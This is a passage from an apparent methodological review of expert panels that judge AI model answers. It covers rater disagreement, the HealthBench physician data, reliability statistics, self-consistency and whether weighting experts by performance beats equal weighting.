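Jafari and colleagues argue that a better rubric could not remove this disagreement, because the psychiatrists disagreed about what an AI should do. But the rubric may have contributed. Responses scored 2 if they had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if they stated the AI's role clearly and recommended professional care when needed. A response with no disclaimer that sensibly referred the user to a doctor fitted neither description. The organisers could have added a rule for this case, but that would have meant choosing between A's position and C's.

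In the harm rubric, a 5 meant no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores would make the responses look safer than A's or B's did. Jafari and colleagues took these scores to mean the opposite, that C considered the responses more harmful, in keeping with C's strictness elsewhere.

This study was mainly about safety and quality, so it provides little evidence of how often psychiatrists disagree on facts. Even "correctness" combined verifiable facts with clinical evidence, professional experience and common sense. Three psychiatrists trained in the United States cannot represent a profession, and with only one person for each approach, nobody can tell whether that approach reflects a professional tradition or a personal habit. The psychiatrists rated each response only once, so their self-consistency is unknown. Jafari and colleagues describe the result as an existence proof and call for other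 panels to repeat the work.

### Publishing verdicts and marking contested claims

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to publish every rater's verdict on every claim. Other researchers can then calculate a majority, weight raters by their performance or look for raters who are unusually strict, which they can't do with only the combined verdicts.

Each rater needs a code that stays the same across claims. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that ignoring who gave which ratings could make differences between AI models look more certain than they were. Cabitza and colleagues also recommend reporting the raters' professions and experience. On a small panel, these details may identify individual raters, so the organisers should get their consent first.

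The organisers can also create a separate class for contested items, meaning claims that still divide the panel at the end of the protocol. They should set the rule in advance, for example that a claim is contested if five raters split three to two.

Raters who hold the same view of a claim can still give different verdicts. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a rater who finds two options reasonable still has to choose one. Two raters may both think that a claim is true in one sense and false in another, yet record opposite verdicts. They may also both choose "true", which hides the ambiguity. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every option they consider reasonable, or adding a clearly defined "maybe" option.

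They tested the effect of this choice on automated graders that judged whether online comments were toxic. The grader that looked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable ratings. Toxicity is more open to interpretation than most factual claims, so the effect may be smaller on a fact-checking panel.

### Scoring a model under two readings

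Contested claims still have to be scored. A lenient score counts them as true, and a strict score counts them as false. In this invented example, a panel has judged 1,000 claims from each of two AI models.

| | Accepted | Contested | Rejected | Error rate, lenient | Error rate, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 960 | 10 | 30 | 3% | 4% |
| Model B | 930 | 50 | 20 | 2% | 7% |

Model B has the lower error rate under the lenient reading, but model A does under the strict reading. If the same share of each model's contested claims is false, the models are equally accurate when that share is 25%, and model A is more accurate when it is higher.

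Leaving out the contested claims would give error rates of 3.0% for model A and 2.1% for model B, much the same as under the lenient reading, so it would not make the comparison neutral. It would also reward a model for making claims that experts find hard to judge. If the organisers publish both readings and the number of contested claims, readers can see that the ranking depends on 60 unresolved verdicts.

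### Scoring against the distribution of verdicts

Another option is to use the proportion of raters who gave each verdict. A claim that three of five raters accept adds 0.6 to the model's score instead of 1. This works well when the split reflects real ambiguity, but it also preserves the raters' mistakes. In the earlier example with 1,000 claims, this method would still give an error rate of 5.3% instead of 3%.

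Distributional scoring is also useful for testing automated graders and other AI systems that give verdicts themselves. Suppose the system says that a claim has probability *q* of being false, and a share *p* of the raters flagged it as false. One measure of error is the Brier score, with each rater's verdict as the outcome (1 for a flag and 0 for a pass):

average error = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term depends only on how divided the raters are, so a grader's error is lowest when *q* equals *p*. If 60% of raters flagged a claim, a grader that outputs 60% has an error of 0.24, and one that outputs 100% has an error of 0.40. If both were scored against the majority verdict alone, the first would have an error of 0.16 and the second an error of 0.

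Reporting disagreement instead of removing it can change which system looks best. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on medical images, including chest X-rays and skin photographs. Scoring against the distribution of labels often reordered the models and sometimes changed which one ranked first. The new rankings were also more stable when the researchers resampled the labels. The researchers recommend reporting both kinds of score.

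Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, doubt that distributional scoring is enough. They compared AI models with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. One task was to say whether an image showed a medical device. When the five labellers agreed, the three radiologists matched their verdict 98% of the time and Gemini 3.0 matched it 72%. When the labellers split three to two, the figures were 67% and 62%, so the model looked almost as good as the radiologists. Across the test's findings, an older model, Gemini 2.5, even appeared better than Gemini 3.0 on the disputed images, although it was worse on the unanimous ones.

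Elangovan and colleagues argue that scoring against the distribution has the same weakness. In the extreme case of an evenly split panel, a coin toss would reproduce the distribution perfectly. They recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. A panel could report one error rate for unanimous claims and another for divided ones, although the unanimous claims will probably be easier.

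Small panels also measure the distribution poorly. If 60% of all qualified specialists would accept a claim, a random panel of five would split three to two in its favour only 35% of the time. In two datasets about unsafe and offensive language, Pandita and colleagues found that measures based on the whole distribution needed the fewest ratings in total when 40 to 100 people rated each item. Few organisers could recruit that many specialists.

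### Whether experts can vote on a fact

The main objection to this approach is that a factual claim can be false however many experts accept it. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* describes a livestock competition in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, but the ox would have weighed the same if everyone had guessed 900. Similarly, the rater who accepted 2006 as the year of the ulcer researchers' Nobel Prize made a mistake, and reporting that verdict as a minority perspective would mislead readers.

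Aroyo and Welty invite this objection by claiming that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus. If so, the ulcer specialists of 1975 would have been right to reject a bacterial cause, even though bacteria were already causing ulcers. But Aroyo and Welty's experiments don't require such a strong claim, because their readers were judging what a sentence expressed, not whether a drug was dangerous.

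Supporters can reply that many claims need interpretation before they are true or false. "Gadolinium agents cause this disease" is true if it means that they can cause it, but false if it means that everyone who receives them will become ill. Once the panel chooses a meaning, the answer depends on what happens to patients, not on a vote. Similarly, a sample has no exact number of plasma cells until someone decides which borderline cells count. Gitau goes further and defines correctness as coherence with a professional standard. This definition works for borderline cells, but it would also make the 1975 panel correct.

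It is unclear how much disagreement on factual panels comes from interpretation. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people rated AI responses or chose between them. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and simple error explained less than a quarter of those cases. Errors probably account for a larger share of disagreement when raters check names, dates and doses, because these leave less room for preference.

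### Four kinds of dispute

A panel therefore needs to know what its members disagree about before it decides how to report the split.

| Dispute about | Example | What could settle it | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The year of a Nobel Prize | A reliable source | The corrected verdict |
| Wording | Whether a drug "causes" a disease that it produces in a few patients | A stated meaning | The verdict under each meaning |
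| Evidence threshold | Whether two small trials show that a drug works | A stated minimum of evidence | Strict and lenient scores |
| Values | Whether a chatbot must say that it is not a professional | A decision about how the chatbot should behave | Each position, separately from accuracy |

Some factual disputes cannot yet be settled. If two specialists disagree about whether a new drug prolongs life by at least a month on average, one of them is wrong, but nobody may know which until a larger trial ends. The organisers should report such a claim as unresolved, without suggesting that both verdicts are correct.

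The organisers need the raters' written reasons to sort the disputes. NewsBench used such reasons to find that most of its disagreements were about thresholds. Having raters score the same claims again is less informative. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a rater believes from how consistently the rater expresses it, and repeated ratings can help separate the two. But a rater who wrongly believes that the prize was in 2006 will make the same mistake every time. Cabitza and colleagues list separating error from subjectivity as an open problem.

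For disputes about values, Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical approach before they start rating. The organisers could report the results for each approach, and a crisis line could give more weight to the one that best fits its work. Each approach would need several raters, or its score could reflect one person's habits.

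## Why experts disagree about the same answer

The four approaches assume different causes of disagreement: unclear thresholds, differences in accuracy, missed evidence, or real differences of opinion between well-informed experts. Two raters may also disagree because the answer is borderline, or because one of them would have given a different verdict on another day.

The largest dataset on this question comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI responses to health questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. For each judgement, a physician read a conversation and an AI response, then recorded whether the response met one written criterion, on matters such as emergency referrals or asking for missing context. Each combination of conversation, response and criterion counts as one case, and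 94% of the 29,511 cases were judged by exactly two physicians. Physicians recorded the criterion as met in 77% of judgements and disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

### Splitting the variance

Borgohain and Mariathas modelled each judgement, coded 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", as a sum of four parts:

judgement = average + physician + criterion + residual

Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance, and differences in how often responses met each criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was residual, which Borgohain and Mariathas attribute to noise from physicians' particular reactions to particular cases and from random variation in how the same physician judges the same case on different occasions.

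However, the model has no separate term for the case. Suppose two physicians agree that one response meets a criterion and that another does not. Neither the physicians' leniency nor the criterion can explain why the two responses were judged differently, so the model puts the difference in the residual. The residual therefore contains real differences between responses as well as noise.

The published totals are enough for a rough estimate of how much the physicians agreed. If 77% of judgements are "met", two judgements drawn at random will match 64.6% of the time. Physicians judging the same case matched 77.5% of the time, so:

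κ ≈ (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

The 22.5% figure counts a case as disputed if any of its physicians differed, which slightly overstates the disagreement between pairs. Chance-corrected agreement was about 0.37, or 0.38 using the pairwise disagreement rate of 22.0%. These values are approximate because the calculation pools all physicians and criteria.

We can use the same figures to divide the residual. When judgements are coded 1 and 0, the variance among physicians judging the same case is half the rate at which two of them disagree, which gives 0.110. Disagreement therefore made up about 61% of the total variance of 0.181.

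| Source of variance | Published model | Approximate split |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' general leniency | 2.4% | 2% |
| Differences between criteria | 15.8% | 16% |
| Residual: differences between cases on which physicians agreed | | 23% |
| Residual: all other disagreement | | 59% |
| Residual, total | 81.8% | 82% |

More than a quarter of the residual is therefore not disagreement. The rest is still by far the largest part of the variance, so the main finding still holds. Most disputes depend on the particular case, and few arise because some experts are generally more lenient than others.

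Borderline responses probably produced many of these disputes. Physicians disagreed in 38.5% of cases when fewer than half of the judgements on a response were favourable, but in only 1.9% when more than 94% were. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because near-unanimous approval leaves little room for disagreement. The relationship was weaker but still present when Borgohain and Mariathas left out the case they were trying to predict.

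Disputed cases were hard to identify in advance. A model that used features such as response length and the wording of the criterion ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing. An organiser who wants to find the disputed claims still needs at least two people to rate each one.

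### Leniency

Differences in physicians' leniency account for only about 4% of the disagreement in HealthBench (0.0043 of 0.110). Seven physicians had unusual rating patterns, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Correcting for leniency would therefore have resolved few disagreements. However, the typical physician's pass rate was about seven percentage points above or below the average, enough to affect a small panel's score.

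A physician can also be strict about one criterion and relaxed about another. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for this, it accounted for roughly 8% of the total variance, about half of what had been attributed to the criterion. On these figures, general leniency and strictness on particular criteria together explain about a sixth of the disagreement. A clearer rubric could reduce differences in strictness on particular criteria, because they reflect how physicians interpret a rule rather than how lenient they are overall.

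A particular panel could still have a serious leniency problem despite these averages. HealthBench had 186 physicians making yes-or-no judgements. The panel of psychiatrists in the previous section had three members, and one of them gave nearly every response the same low score for boundaries and disclaimers.

### Missing information and medical uncertainty

Physicians had separately labelled some HealthBench conversations by type of uncertainty. A question might leave out necessary context, be ambiguously worded, or have no settled answer in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these labels to 8,526 cases.

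| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when context was missing or the wording was ambiguous as when there was no uncertainty. Medical uncertainty alone made almost no difference (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25).

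Missing information matters more in practice than Borgohain and Mariathas suggest. They play it down because the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in whether a case was disputed. This figure is misleadingly small because whether two physicians split on one case is largely unpredictable, even if the probability of a split is known exactly. If the disagreement rate for questions with missing or ambiguous information fell to 13.2%, disputes in these 8,526 cases would fall by about 31%, from roughly 1,640 to 1,130.

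That estimate assumes the missing information caused the extra disagreement. The reported odds ratio matches the raw percentages, so it does not adjust for differences in the criteria. If physicians had to apply harder criteria to incomplete questions, some of the gap would come from the criteria. Still, organisers can easily test the missing-information explanation by telling some raters what to assume. For example, two specialists may disagree about whether a dose is safe because one pictures a healthy adult and the other a patient with kidney disease. Telling both to assume a healthy adult would settle this without changing the question the AI model had to answer.

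The result for medical uncertainty is harder to apply to factual accuracy, although it seems to count against the idea that experts disagree because the evidence is unsettled. The physicians were judging whether a response met a criterion, and many of the criteria may not have concerned facts. Borgohain and Mariathas used three AI models to classify the criteria, and the models labelled 70% of them as normative, meaning that they concerned what a response should do, though their labels agreed only moderately. Two physicians could agree that a response should admit that the evidence on a treatment is mixed, yet disagree about whether the treatment works. HealthBench therefore provides little evidence about how often specialists would disagree if they had to mark the claim that the treatment works as true or false.

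### Why published reliability varies so much

Other studies report reliability ranging from none to almost perfect for expert ratings of AI answers. Some of these figures are for a single rater and others are for a panel's average, and not all of them measure accuracy alone.

The figures in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (Mohsin, 2025) are among the lowest. Five raters scored AI answers about annual reports from seven large US technology companies. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (Kremer, Knitza and colleagues, 2026), five rheumatologists rated answers to 80 questions from patient organisations about diseases such as lupus. In *Anesthesiologists' Assessment of the Correctness, Completeness, and Coherence of ChatGPT Answers* (Werry, Barry and colleagues, 2026), 26 anaesthetists and trainees rated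 answers to ten common patient questions. The highest figure comes from *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026), where three specialists in oral and maxillofacial surgery scored 900 answers to questions about a German guideline on oral cancer.

| Study | What the figure covers | Scores | Published figure | Reliability of one rater |
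|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohsin | Factual accuracy, separately for each AI model | Model averages of 3.8 to 4.2 out of 5 | ICC −0.02 to 0.10 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Werry and colleagues | Correctness | Medians of 3 to 4 out of 5 for each answer | ICC 0.64 for the mean of 26 | About 0.06 |
| Kremer and colleagues | Physicians' ratings, not broken down by criterion | Correctness averages of 1.2 to 2.0, where 1 is best | ICC 0.109 | 0.109 |
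| Philipp and colleagues | Correct or incorrect, separately for each AI model | 18% to 66% correct | Mean kappa 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Vollmer and colleagues | Accuracy compared with the guideline | Model averages of 2.5 to 3.8 out of 5 | ICC 0.959 for the mean of three | About 0.89 |

The last column puts the figures on a similar footing. An ICC of R for the mean of *k* raters corresponds to this value for one rater:

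ICC for one rater = R / [k − (k − 1)R]

The conversion matters most for the anaesthetists, whose 0.64 describes the average of 26 people. A single anaesthetist's rating was less reliable than a single rheumatologist's, even though the rheumatologists' figure was only 0.109. The anaesthetists' study also used a version of the ICC that ignores differences in leniency. *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, a study of answers about human papillomavirus, reports an ICC for accuracy of 0.20 for one expert and 0.55 for the average of five.

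Kappa for a yes-or-no verdict is close to a single-rater ICC, so the two can be roughly compared. Even across these comparable statistics, reliability ranges from about zero to 0.89, so the choice of statistic explains only part of the difference.

### When the answers are too similar

An ICC will be low if all the answers are about equally good, even if the raters nearly always give scores within a point of each other. Statisticians call this problem restricted range.

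The surgeons in Vollmer and colleagues' study rated each answer's clarity as well as its accuracy. The average clarity score was between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 for every AI model, and the ICC for one surgeon was about 0.48, compared with 0.89 for accuracy. Yet the surgeons agreed more closely on clarity, since the published figures imply that a single surgeon's rating was typically off by about 0.3 points for clarity and 0.4 for accuracy. If the answers had differed as little in accuracy as they did in clarity, the accuracy ICC for one surgeon would have fallen to about 0.3, even with the surgeons rating just as precisely.

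Restricted range probably explains much of the low reliability for the financial reports and connective tissue diseases, where most scores were high. Mohsin also calculated the ICC separately for each AI model, which removed any differences between models. But restricted range cannot be the whole explanation, because one of Mohsin's raters gave Gemini an average of 4.57 for factual accuracy and another gave 3.86. The raters had backgrounds in engineering and language technology, not financial analysis. Some questions also asked for opinions, such as which business strategy would suit the company best, and it is unclear what factual accuracy means for an opinion.

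When answers vary widely in quality, a panel can seem more reliable than it is for a particular purpose. In the guideline study, differences between questions accounted for 71% of the variance in accuracy, so the surgeons may have agreed mainly about which questions the AI models answered badly. Comparing two models' answers to the same question is harder, and the ICC of 0.89 does not show how reliably one surgeon could do it.

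A panel should therefore report the typical gap between raters' scores in points, or the percentage of opposite verdicts, alongside the ICC or kappa. If the gap is small and the ICC is low, the answers were probably too similar to rank, but the panel may still give a good estimate of their average quality.

### When raters have a reference answer

The two most reliable panels in the table both had a reference answer. The surgeons in Vollmer et al. compared each response with an answer taken from the guideline and gave a 5 for full agreement. They had also rated ten trial responses together and discussed their differences. The ten physicians in Philipp et al. had a reference answer but no discussion or calibration session. Their kappa of 0.61 suggests that raters can reach fair agreement without either if the task is narrow enough.

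The German physicians also rated how difficult each question was, but without a reference. Their alpha was only 0.21, compared with 0.60 for correctness. The same physicians rated the same questions for both, so the choice of experts cannot explain the difference. It may come from the reference answer, from the different scales, or from the fact that difficulty depends on what a physician already knows.

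A reference answer changes the question from "Is this true?" to "Does this match the text?", which is easier to agree on, but the two experts who compared medical claims with Cochrane reviews still reached a kappa of only 0.52. None of these studies gave the reference to some raters and withheld it from others, and the panels differed in many other ways, so we cannot tell how much of the gap between 0.1 and 0.9 comes from the reference and how much from the spread of answer quality.

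### Whether experts agree with themselves

No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so nobody can tell how many disputes came from inconsistency. Repeat ratings would allow a simple estimate:

share of disagreement due to inconsistency = rate at which raters contradict themselves / rate at which two raters disagree

Two HealthBench physicians disagreed on 22% of cases. Inconsistency would account for about 23% of this disagreement if physicians reversed 5% of their own judgements on a second reading, and 68% if they reversed 15%. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the residual, based on a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time. This is weak evidence about AI evaluation because biopsies are very different from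 written answers.

A few studies have collected repeat ratings of AI answers, but most are tiny. In *Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions* (Smyth and Tsichlaki, 2026), a consultant orthodontist rated 60 chatbot answers about jaw surgery, then rated 20 of them again four weeks later. Taken literally, the kappas for accuracy show that the consultant agreed more with a second researcher (0.812) than with their own earlier ratings (0.691).

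The comparison is unreliable because the first figure covers only 20 answers and the second covers all 60. The researchers had also decided beforehand to give any refusal the lowest accuracy score, so Gemini's three refusals made it easier for the two raters to agree.

*Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, a study of advice on nerve pain in the lower back, found the more expected result that reviewers agreed with their own earlier ratings more than with each other. Kappa averaged about 0.86 for one reviewer's repeat ratings and 0.81 for the other's, compared with 0.73 between the two reviewers. But with only nine clinical questions, the standard errors for agreement between the reviewers were as large as 0.23. CQA-Eval also had few repeat ratings, and their results depended on whether physicians rated sentences or whole answers.

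More worryingly, the surgeons in the guideline study appear to have changed their standard between two rounds of rating. They rated some of the answers again after the researchers had removed citations that might reveal which models had access to the guideline. The average accuracy score for one of these models, a custom version of GPT-5, rose from 3.80 in the first round to 4.78 in the second. The three surgeons still agreed closely with one another (an ICC of 0.965 for their average), so the usual reliability statistic did not reveal the change.

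Vollmer and colleagues think the surgeons' expectations may have raised the scores. Even without the citations, the surgeons correctly guessed 98.5% of the time whether a model had used the guideline. The scores may also have risen because the second round covered only 50 of the custom model's original 150 answers and mixed them with answers from different models. Organisers can detect such a shift by including some earlier answers, unchanged, in later rounds.

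Repeat ratings need not be expensive, but 20 are too few. If raters reverse 10 of 100 repeated verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for the true reversal rate is about 6% to 17%. On a panel with HealthBench's level of disagreement, raters' inconsistency with themselves could then explain between a quarter and nearly four-fifths of the disputes. With 40 reversals in 400 repeats, that share would narrow to between about a third and three-fifths. The organisers should mix the repeats in with new claims, unmarked, and wait several weeks before showing them, since raters who remember their first verdict will look more consistent than they are.

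How a panel should handle a three-to-two split depends on how often raters reverse their own verdicts. If they do so often, the two dissenters may not hold a minority view, and collecting more verdicts would be more useful than asking them to defend their positions. If reversals are rare, the split reflects stable differences, and the raters' written reasons are worth studying.

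## Whether performance weights beat equal weights on new questions

Performance weights are useful only if the experts who do well on seed questions also do better than their colleagues on new questions. Early comparisons with equal weights did not test this, because researchers scored both methods on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights. Performance weights won such comparisons in 44 of the first 45 studies that used Cooke's classical model, and Colson and Cooke report wins in 32 of the next 33.

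*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out two problems with the first of these results. The researchers behind that result judged the methods by the same score that sets the weights, which may have favoured performance weights. They also tested the methods on the same seeds they used to set the weights, so raters who were only lucky could look skilled. Suppose five raters each judge 80% of claims correctly. On 20 seeds, the best of them will get about 18 right on average. That rater will look 90% accurate but will still judge only 80% of new claims correctly.

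### Testing the weights on held-out seeds

The ideal test would compare performance weights with equal weights on the questions the experts were hired to answer, once the answers are known. This is rarely possible, because organisations usually consult experts on questions that nobody can settle soon. Researchers therefore use cross-validation. They hide some of the seed questions, calculate the performance weights from the rest, and score both methods on the hidden ones. They repeat this with other seed questions hidden and average the results. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to hide two.

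If researchers hide most of the seed questions, the weights depend on very few questions and are mostly luck. Hiding only one or two makes the weights more stable, but then researchers can hardly tell whether performance weights do better than equal weights.

In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen tested performance weights on 14 of the early studies by hiding one seed question at a time, and they did better than equal weights in nine. This was weak evidence, because if the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do at least this well in about one in five such tests. Lin and Cheng extended the test and found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies but not in a larger set of 40. Colson and Cooke are wary of both results because some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those of the standard software.

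Cooke replied to Clemen that hiding one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Hiding a question gives more weight to the experts who answered it badly, and those weights are then used to predict its answer. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts who forecast coin tosses. One always gives heads an 80% chance and the other always gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, their records are equally good, so they get equal weights and their combined forecast is 50%. If the researchers hide one of the tails, the first expert has the better record on the other nine tosses and gets four times the weight. The combined forecast then gives the hidden tail only a 32% chance. If they hide a head instead, the forecast gives heads only a 32% chance.

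The example depends on the sample having exactly as many heads as tails. Over many random samples, hiding one toss gives an unbiased estimate of how well weights based on nine tosses would predict a tenth, as long as the score is a simple average over tosses. Clemen instead pooled the predictions and scored them as a set, which may have introduced some bias. But the example also shows a weakness of performance weights, since a single toss changed them from equal to four-to-one.

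Later researchers hid more seeds at a time. Cooke split the seeds from 13 large panels in half and used each half to predict the other. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every possible split, or 1,022 for a study with ten seeds. Colson and Cooke preferred to hide 20% of the seeds, because the resulting weights were fairly stable and close to the original study's. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi applied the same method to a larger set of studies in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020).

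| Test | Seeds hidden | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | 20% | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20% | 42 of 49 studies |

These tests overlap. The 49 studies include the 33, for example, and some of the 62 were parts of a single large study with the same experts. After Colson and Cooke removed the split studies and those already in their own set, performance weights won in 31 of the remaining 40. Cooke or his co-authors also ran most of the tests. Still, performance weights won far more often than they would have by chance.

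The advantage of performance weights was much smaller on hidden seeds than on the original ones. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the combined score for performance weights was on average 3.36 times that for equal weights on the original seeds, but only 1.44 times on hidden ones. Results on the original seeds also did not reliably predict when performance weights would do worse than equal weights. In a study of surgical procedures, performance weights scored 1.7 times as high as equal weights on the original seeds but less than half as high on hidden ones.

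### How less accurate weights can still win

The combined score is statistical accuracy multiplied by information, which is higher when ranges are narrower. On hidden seeds, performance weights had about 75% of the statistical accuracy of equal weights but twice the information. Multiplying 0.75 by 2 gives 1.5, close to the overall advantage of 1.44.

Suppose two experts estimate the percentage of an AI model's claims that are false. One gives a range of 2% to 4%, and the other gives 6% to 12%. Equal weights produce a range of roughly 2% to 12%. Performance weights might ignore the second expert and produce 2% to 4%. If the true figure is 3%, both ranges contain it and the narrow one is more useful, but if it is 5%, only the wide range contains it. Over many questions, equal weights will miss the true figure less often than performance weights but give less precise answers.

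Cooke and colleagues consider this a good trade. In their 49 studies, statistical accuracy on hidden seeds averaged 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5.

But the sets of hidden seeds were very small, often only two questions. A panel whose 90% ranges miss one of two true values still gets a statistical accuracy score of 0.19, while a panel that misses five out of ten gets about 0.01. Colson and Cooke argue that a small test set weakens the test equally for both methods. However, a small set mainly makes overconfidence harder to detect and still fully rewards narrow ranges, so it probably favours performance weights.

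Other measures also favour performance weights, but less strongly. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) compared a new way of combining experts' judgements with equal weights and the classical model on the first 45 studies, using a score based on the probability that a forecast had given to the true value. The probability that the new method had a better average score was 99.9% against equal weights, but only 66% against the classical model. This suggests that the classical model also did better than equal weights, although this comparison is indirect.

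A panel that gives true-or-false verdicts has no ranges for weighting to narrow, so the accuracy of experts' best estimates may be a more relevant measure. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' best estimates produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the full distributions. Performance weights reduced the error by only about another 12%, and that was on the same seed questions used to set the weights.

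### Whether experts really differ

Another way to test performance weights is to check whether experts' scores differ more than they would by luck. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke, in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, test this without holding out any seed questions. For each seed question, they randomly redistribute the panel's answers among the experts, so that each "scrambled expert" has a mixture of everyone's answers. If experts differed only by luck, the scores of real panels would look much like those of scrambled ones.

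Scrambling changes the scores because statistical accuracy depends on an expert's whole set of answers. When a few experts give most of the bad answers, they score close to zero and their colleagues score well. Scrambling spreads the bad answers across the panel, so nearly everyone scores poorly.

Cooke and colleagues scrambled each of their 49 panels 1,000 times. By luck alone, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should have been higher than 95% of the scrambled averages for two or three panels, but it was higher for 20. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

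This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at this task. Equal weights could still be as good as performance weights, although Cooke and colleagues argue that this evidence rules that out. If there are too few seed questions to show which experts are better, equal weights can do better even when experts differ in skill. The lasting difference may also be that some experts habitually give ranges that are too narrow, which would not matter for a panel that records only verdicts.

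The scrambled panels reproduced the real panels' lowest scores less closely than their highest scores, so consistently weak experts may be easier to identify than consistently strong ones.

### Results from other kinds of panel

Hemming and colleagues applied the classical model to the eight groups in the Great Barrier Reef study, using 13 seeds. The median group's combined score was 0.41 with equal weights, and 0.50 and 0.60 with the two versions of performance weights that choose the best cut-off. Median statistical accuracy did not improve, so the gain came from narrower ranges. In some groups, the weighted best estimates were less accurate than those of a typical individual. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights are not guaranteed to improve results, even though they tested the weights on the same seeds they used to set them.

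Yes-or-no forecasts are closer to the verdicts of a fact-checking panel. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2018) analysed a tournament in which groups of about ten people forecast political events, such as whether Turkey would release a Kurdish leader by a certain date. The organisers put the best forecasters from the previous year into one group without telling them. This group was more accurate than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Weighting its members by performance improved its accuracy slightly, but again not significantly. The researchers had already removed most of the weaker forecasters, so the weights may have had little left to correct.

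*Chimeric forecasting* (2022) tested performance weights on predictions of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States. The weights made little difference to the combined human forecasts of cases. For deaths, they made the human forecasts worse with one method of filling in missing predictions and better with another. A panel whose raters often abstain would face a similar problem.

The closest test in AI comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which used seed questions to weight AI models that answered the same questions. A simple majority vote was competitive when all the models were strong, but the advantage of Cooke's weights became clearer when the panel included unreliable models. In the earlier test of nine AI judges, however, weighting by tested accuracy made almost no difference.

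None of these studies used seed questions to weight people who were rating AI answers. The case for doing so is therefore indirect.

### When weighting should help an AI panel

Most of the evidence for performance weights comes from questions that experts could not look up. In *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues (2014) encouraged their experts to use any source, but the experts still did not know the answers to the seed questions. Someone checking an AI model's claim about a drug dose can often find the answer in a guideline. Once several raters have found the same guideline, differences in what they remember matter much less.

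Raters may still differ in how carefully they search and how well they read the evidence. These differences could be large and lasting, but the elicitation studies did not measure them. The HealthBench data show that physicians differed little in general leniency, but not whether some were more accurate.

Performance weights are most likely to help when a few raters are much better than the rest. In the 49 studies, the combined score of performance weights on hidden seeds averaged 2.1 times that of equal weights when the best expert had a statistical accuracy above 0.5, but 1.2 times when the best expert scored lower. Organisers can check whether the differences between raters last by splitting the seeds in half and comparing the raters' scores on the two halves. If the best raters on one half are no better than average on the other, the weights would mostly reflect luck.

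The organisers also need enough seeds. In *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, Huang, Broomell and Golman designed a statistical test that recommends a weighted average only when the data make it unlikely that a simple average would be better. They tried it on simulated panels of five people. The table shows the average results for four weighting methods that often gave clearly unequal weights.

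| Past judgements per person | Recommended weights when they were better | Recommended weights when equal weights were better |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 53% | 8% |
| 64 | 83% | 9% |
| 128 | 99% | 5% |

Cross-validation wrongly recommended the weights more often. With 32 judgements per person, it did so in 20% of the cases where equal weights were better. Huang and colleagues also analysed real forecasts by professional economists. About 32 past forecasts per person were enough to trust one set of weights for inflation, and 48 were usually enough for unemployment. A panel that gives true-or-false verdicts would probably need more judgements per person, because a wrong verdict doesn't show how far off the rater was, as a forecasting error does.

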